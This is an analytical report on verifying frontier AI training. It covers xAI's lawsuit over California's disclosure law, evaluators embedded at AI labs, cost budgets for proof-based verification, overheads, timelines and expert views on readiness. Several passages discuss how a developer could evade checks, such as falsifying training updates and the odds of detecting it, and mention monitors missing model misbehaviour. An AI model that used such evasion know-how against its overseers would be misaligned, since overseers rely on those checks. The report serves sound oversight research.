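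Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025, three days before the disclosure duty took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law would take its property without compensation, compel it to speak and leave it unsure what to disclose.

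Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted the property claim before any court had ruled on it. A company can state that it filters its data without revealing how, even if the method is valuable. Hattingh conceded that outsiders can't judge the value of a secret they haven't seen, and that giving the information to a regulator might meet part of the public's need for it.

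In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own secrets "generalized" and "abstract". xAI hadn't shown how its datasets differed from those of its competitors, and two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already published summaries of theirs. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

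An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited earlier decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remained in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

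xAI told the court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. But the company has itself published a summary, which names only broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties. Summaries as vague as this reveal few secrets, and they are also of little use to a Verifier. Nobody could use one to find out whether Norland had trained on a forbidden dataset, and AB 2013 doesn't provide for anyone to check that a summary is true.

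Legal experts fear that a broad appeal ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could overturn other AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Hattingh expects laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to be safer, partly because they exempt trade secrets. But that exemption could make compliance harder to verify, because the details a company most wants to withhold may be the ones that show whether it complied.

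### Telling a regulator in confidence

The EU AI Act lets regulators see information that the public cannot. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

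In exchange, Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties would conflict with having the Verifier keep detailed records for years, so the Prover would have to keep the records instead.

Confidentiality duties make it unlawful for an official to pass on Norland's training recipe, but they don't stop a hacker from stealing it from the official's computer. A company also can't easily prove that a rival learned of an idea through such a theft. A company with €20 billion in sales risks a fine of at most €600 million for refusing to cooperate. If it valued its secrets at more than that, it might prefer to pay the fine, although the Commission can also require it to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission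 has held these powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how well the confidentiality duties work.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government might therefore owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. The same could apply to a regulator that collected AI training records in confidence and later published them.

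### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls on each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator test whether its controls and monitoring work, and to send the results to an independent committee of its board. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard, so the companies negotiate the details themselves. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028.

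The same month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

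Anthropic then gave one evaluator much broader access. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture from them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. METR is supposed to read this material and publish its conclusions instead.

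METR had already worked this way on a smaller scale. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers used a version of an Anthropic risk report that contained five passages missing from the public version, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described the terms in some detail. The table compares those terms with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

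| Evaluator | What it may see | What the company can withhold | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk teams do | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anything outside that review | Only with Anthropic's approval |
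| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, for four months | Material it considers secret, risky or technically infeasible to share | Redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Anything beyond the agreed access | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside the company |

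OpenAI also decides which of its employees the Apollo team may question freely. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can likewise report which requests OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A reader of the public report may therefore learn that evidence is missing without learning what it was.

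OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like" access in September, but Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

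METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to inspecting a training run. It will sample checkpoints and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed, but it won't check how much compute or which data the run used. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but not to the architecture, so it couldn't re-run a segment of training to check whether a transcript was genuine. Even under the broadest of these arrangements, the Verifier would therefore have to take the company's word that the record is authentic, which is the first thing it needs to establish.

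The teams are also small for the amount of material they receive, a problem that more access to secrets would not solve. Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of inspectors with rotating staff, while METR's six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR and another research group had earlier spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the groups left much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, although they rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

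### Companies can rely on procedure more than states can

Within one country, the case for protecting secrets through procedure is fairly strong. Bank inspectors, drug regulators and financial auditors read confidential material and face legal or contractual penalties if they misuse it. An evaluator who leaked a laboratory's secrets would probably never work in the industry again. The October negotiations suggest that some of the companies' demands were opening positions, since Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings within about ten days of reportedly seeking strict control.

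AI evaluators are less independent than bank inspectors. AI companies can choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see, which banks can't do with their regulators, and some evaluators depend on the companies for business. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, already had a commercial partnership with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators also give thieves another place to steal secrets from. METR disclosed this year that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

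Between rival states, the inspector's own government may want the secrets and reward a leak that a domestic regulator would punish. Managed access at chemical plants still works under these conditions, but its inspectors look for a short list of substances, and the rest of what a plant contains is rarely of strategic value. In an AI audit, the record that proves compliance also shows how to build the model. Procedures can determine who enters the trusted cluster and what they take out, but the technical protections would have to hold even if one of those people were a spy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, treats oversight, proofs and monitoring infrastructure as complementary for a similar task.

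States may also cite secrecy when they have another reason to refuse. War on the Rocks points out that a country which expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. Such a country would probably object to inspections even if they leaked no secrets, and an outsider could not easily tell whether secrecy was its real reason. The same doubt applies to 1963, when a government that wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons could have cited the fear of spies to avoid a ban.

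These cases are too few to show how often procedures fail to protect secrets. Even if four independent inspection regimes had all kept every secret, the true failure rate could still be one in two, because a rate that high would produce four successes about 6% of the time. The cases are also not a random sample. Treaties with inspections exist mainly where states already considered the risk tolerable, and proposals that governments rejected early for fear of spying leave little record. Advocates also choose examples that favor their position. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 by listing food, drug and car laws that industry resisted and that later made products safer, but it omits any disclosure rule that failed or did damage. The embedded evaluators work only at companies that volunteered, under terms those companies accepted.

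## Estimates of cost and time, and expert judgement of readiness

A developer that accepted the risk to its secrets might still reject verification as too expensive. Shavit names three running costs: pausing chips to save snapshots, storing training transcripts until the Verifier asks for them, and re-running parts of training. All three probably grow in proportion to the Prover's compute. Later designs add the costs of proofs, new hardware, inspectors, delay, and the engineering work needed to keep a run reproducible.

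The Prover pays for most of the verification. Its chips run more slowly, its disks hold the records, and its engineers maintain the reproducible software. It also has to produce any zero-knowledge proofs, because nobody else may see the secret data. The Verifier pays the inspectors. If each cost $300,000 a year, the 232 in Shavit's estimate would cost about $70 million a year, less than the cost of one large training run. The two sides would presumably share the cost of a trusted cluster and of re-running training there. Chipmakers would first pay for new security hardware and then charge more for their chips. If verification delays a model's release, the developer loses sales and its customers wait longer for a better model.

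### A budget for a $100 million run

Suppose Norland spends $100 million on training a dense model with 405 billion weights under the zero-knowledge plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They estimate that the plan would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of training. The table breaks down this estimate and adds the cost of proofs. It also includes the slowdown from tensor parallelism, which they discuss but leave out of their total.

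| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers in a fixed order | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimated, assuming an optimised program |
| Storing the latest 100 steps (81 terabytes) | $50,000 a year | Estimated |
| Proof of the first training step | $1,000 | Estimated, for a small batch |
| Proofs of sampled operations and steps | $326,000 | Estimated |
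| Subtotal | $2.5–10.1 million | |
| Fixed order of addition with tensor parallelism | $6–10 million | Estimated; chips may avoid some of the delay |
| Total | $8.5–20.1 million | |

The $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of single operations at $12 each, 500 checks of half a layer's work at $60 each, 100 checks of six layers in a row at $360 each, and ten proofs of a complete step at $14,000 each. These prices are based on a cost of $2 per hour for one chip. A Verifier who only wanted to enforce a limit on total FLOP could do so for $15,000 to $25,000.

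A Verifier who feared other kinds of cheating would have to spend far more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving 500 to 1,000 random steps in full would cost $7 million to $14 million. If Norland had falsified a single update out of 100,000, spending $14 million would give the Verifier a 1% chance of finding it. A 90% chance would require proving 90,000 steps, which would cost about $1.3 billion.

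The table leaves out salaries. Norland's engineers would have to translate its training code into the private specification, maintain special versions of the communication software, and test every change for repeatability. Ten engineers at $500,000 a year would add $5 million. The number of engineers is a guess, but whatever it is, the cost wouldn't be much lower for a smaller run. A slowdown of 8.2% would also lengthen a 90-day run by about a week.

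### What it costs to keep every step

The $50,000 for storage covers only the latest 100 steps. At the same price per terabyte, storing all 100,000 steps, which takes 81 petabytes, would cost $50 million a year, half as much as the training.

Norland could instead save a checkpoint every 100 steps and recreate the steps between them. To resume training exactly, it would also need to save the optimizer state. With the usual 32-bit copies, each checkpoint would take about 5.7 terabytes, and storing 1,000 of them would cost $3.5 million a year. But repeating one step of a $100 million run costs about $1,000, and Norland would have to repeat 50 steps on average to reach a random one. Re-running steps to answer the ten full-step challenges would therefore cost about $500,000, more than the whole programme of proofs. If the Verifier also spread its 10,000 small checks at random over the finished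 run, Norland would have to repeat most of the training.

The small checks take little computation only if the Verifier asks for a step while its weights are still in storage. A step would take about 58 seconds on 16,384 H100s running at the speed of Norland's earlier run, so the 100 stored steps would cover a little over an hour and a half. An automatic system could send its challenges within that time, but the Verifier couldn't go back months later to check a new suspicion.

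Checking as the run proceeds saves storage in other designs too. On networks with up to 500,000 weights, Nguyen and colleagues committed to one epoch at a time and kept 5 to 17 times less data than if they had stored every checkpoint until verification. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats sampled stretches of training between saved states. By the paper's own accounting, another method has 4.75 times OVIG's verification overhead and needs about 1,150 times as much storage and data transfer. The overhead falls further if the stretches are longer or the committee audits fewer of them. But longer stretches let honest runs drift further apart, and fewer audits lower the chance of detection. By the deterrence formula, halving that chance doubles the penalty needed to deter cheating.

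### How much overhead is acceptable?

The table collects overheads for other methods, with the conditions behind each figure.

| Method | Overhead | Kind of figure | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of a data centre | Under 0.01% of the upfront cost | Estimated | Cankaya, with a limit on total traffic |
| Weight snapshots | 0.4% of training time on 3,820 chips, almost 12% on 100,000 | Assumed | Shavit's design, with one-second pauses |
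| Memorisation tests and re-running one segment in 18 | About 7% of the run's computation | Estimated | Choi and colleagues, GPT-2 |
| Nvidia's protected mode | 10–13% longer training | Measured | Asad and Grunseid, one server, 16-bit training |
| Signed record of every update | Up to 19% longer training | Measured | Liu and Sharma, up to 2 billion weights |
| Full reference run and spot checks | 150–230% of one training run | Measured | Nguyen and colleagues, up to 500,000 weights |
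| Proofs of a finished model's replies | About 72 times the computing time | Measured | FlashProve |
| Proofs of light fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the step's duration | Measured | Xia and colleagues, 3 to 13 billion weights |

Shavit thinks Provers would comply much more easily if verification added 1% to each dollar of training compute than if it added 20%. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Both figures are judgements, and neither author cites a survey of developers. They are also not directly comparable, because Shavit's is a share of spending on training compute and Cankaya's is a share of the hardware's price. A tap that costs little compared with the chips might still slow training, and a software change that needs no new equipment might still waste a tenth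 of the chips' time.

Of the methods in the table, only the taps have an overhead clearly below 1%, and they don't record the traffic inside the data centre. The zero-knowledge plan adds between 2.5% and 10.1% to the price of the run without tensor parallelism, and might reach Shavit's 20% with it. A regime that combined several methods would also combine their overheads. If fixed addition made training 8.2% longer and protected mode added 13% on top, a 90-day run would take about 110 days.

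### How long it would take to build

Cankaya wants a retrofit that governments could deploy in weeks or months, which is a design requirement rather than a forecast. That timeline depends on suppliers already making the parts and being able to increase production quickly, and on both states letting guards and inspectors into their data centres. It also excludes the time needed to build and test the Secure Gateway Device, which exists only as a software simulation.

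Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept that a developer could deploy would take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. This estimate depends on coordinated progress on their thirteen open problems and covers only the pre-training of dense models. They estimate six to ten years for custom verification chips, which would have to be designed, manufactured, certified and installed across whole clusters. They argue that an open design that several countries had to agree on would take even longer. Petrie and Aarne, who favour special hardware, had hoped to have theirs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Researchers seem more optimistic about their own approach than about a competing one.

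Training will change during any of these periods. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 125 times as large after 36 months. Developers have been moving from 16-bit arithmetic towards 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but the planned proofs check 16-bit and 32-bit operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to write separate checks by hand for each type of chip, and they leave mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning to later extensions. In 2029 their system might therefore verify a kind of training that frontier developers by then use only in combination with other kinds.

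### What experts say is ready

Baker and colleagues made the most detailed assessment. They reviewed the literature, looked for ways to defeat each verification method, and interviewed 18 specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They sorted the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would help | Main obstacle |
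|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems; trusted clusters still to build |
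| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence on their own | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Whistleblower programmes are the closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Interviews and intelligence work also have precedents. Baker and colleagues expect that a Prover could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, and conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but a plausible solution may fail when someone builds it. In their own interviews, they asked specialists to point out errors or answer narrow technical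 questions, not to judge readiness. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers' summary, reports that many of the approaches discussed were not yet ready for use at scale, but that participants thought recent advances in cryptography, confidential computing and formal methods were making stronger checks feasible. Participants gave considerable attention to proving which finished model is running, because this looked possible and commercially useful. The summary lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computation, among directions for future research.

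In a November paper for the Safe AI Forum on cooperation between the United States and China, Shih and colleagues likewise found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They think practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies.

Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, citing earlier work that found no technological hurdle to periodic visits to data centres. Its drawbacks are the labour it requires and the gaps between visits. The most demanding kind of audit combines short-notice visits, hardware checks, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Ansari quotes the researchers who defined this level of audit, who call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

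More optimistic statements tend to concern a narrower task. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that confidential computing is probably enough to start with, and that an approach piloted by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute could be used at scale today. But OpenMined's work concerns confidential audits of models, which don't show that a training record is authentic. The workshop summary says current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training of the most powerful models. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of a finished model's replies, under the limits described earlier, but not of a frontier training run.

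### Interests and funding

Many of these judgements come from people assessing their own work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues priced their own plan, and Cankaya set the requirements for Cankaya's own design. Amodo builds prototypes of the verification technology that it argues the United States and China need. The field is also small. Baker and colleagues counted only a handful of papers explicitly about verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists authors from more than 20 institutions, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the affiliation of one of Baker's co-authors. Agreement between such reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

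Sceptics have mostly criticised individual methods. In 2023 Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for large training runs, and Baker and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the objection applies to systems that try to prove every operation.

Public figures for research funding are scarce. The workshop summary advertises rapid research grants, an incubator for new organisations and jobs at Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND, but gives no totals. The only sum it mentions is a $10,000 honorarium for winning proposals to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Lucid has raised $13 million from investors, about an eighth of the cost of Norland's $100 million run.

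The think tank IFP reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical skills. These are proposals to start preparing, and they do not show that a verification system is ready.

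### Would such a regime be unwieldy?

The case that it would be rests on three claims:

1. Many of the costs are fixed, so they fall hardest on smaller developers.
2. Strict checks make companies and states less willing to take part.
3. Rules and equipment take so long to agree and build that training methods change first.

Norland's budget supports the claim about smaller developers. If verification costs $5 million in engineering plus 5% of the cost of training, it adds 5.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run, 10% to that of a $100 million run, and 55% to that of a $10 million run.

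The usual reply to concerns about cost is to monitor only the largest runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the threshold for their methods could rise from thousands of advanced chips to hundreds of thousands. This would spare most companies, but those just above the threshold could still struggle. At the price per FLOP of Norland's $100 million run, a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $26 million, and verification would add 24% to that. Shared software for translating training code would help these companies most.

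Even with a high threshold, small projects still have some duties. In Shavit's design, the Prover has to keep transcripts even for small runs on monitored chips. Shavit suggests exempting some chips used for education and small-scale research, where compliance would cost too much, but a cheater could then use any exempt chip.

Shavit cites the history of arms control, which suggests that the strictest possible verification may make compliance less likely. Suppose a strict regime catches 95% of violations on the chips it covers, but the owners of only half the world's chips join. A looser regime covers 90% of the chips and catches 75% of the violations on them. If violations were spread evenly across all chips, the strict regime would catch 47.5% of them and the looser one 67.5%. Cheaters are more likely to stay out, which would lower both figures.

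Sampling makes verification less burdensome because the Verifier repeats or proves only a small part of the work. Shavit also suggests developing cheap, less precise checks and running expensive ones only when something looks wrong. These savings are much larger when a rule limits total computation than when a single false step or a few forbidden documents would break it.

Companies could share some information without an elaborate system. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a blog version of the think tank's recommendations, urges them to publish more about how computing, data and model design relate to capabilities. It argues that the risk to secrets is manageable because most frontier companies in both countries already know the industry-wide figures. Publishing would cost little, but a Verifier would still have to trust the figures.

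Cankaya proposes handling changing rules by recording detailed evidence now and deciding later which tests to run on it. A new rule would then need a new program instead of new hardware, as long as the taps already record what the rule concerns. This wouldn't help if developers moved an important part of training to links the taps don't cover.

Shavit also points out that much of the equipment has other uses. Protected chips make models harder to steal, cloud companies could prove to customers that their data stayed private, and a trusted cluster would let outside auditors test a model without taking a copy. A company that already wanted protected mode for security would not attribute the mode's 10% to 13% slowdown to verification. But storing petabytes of old checkpoints or admitting a rival state's inspectors has no obvious benefit of this kind.

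The cost of verification also has to be compared with the cost of going without it. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. They argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, American companies might sell more of them without giving up the restrictions' security aim. They don't estimate the added revenue.
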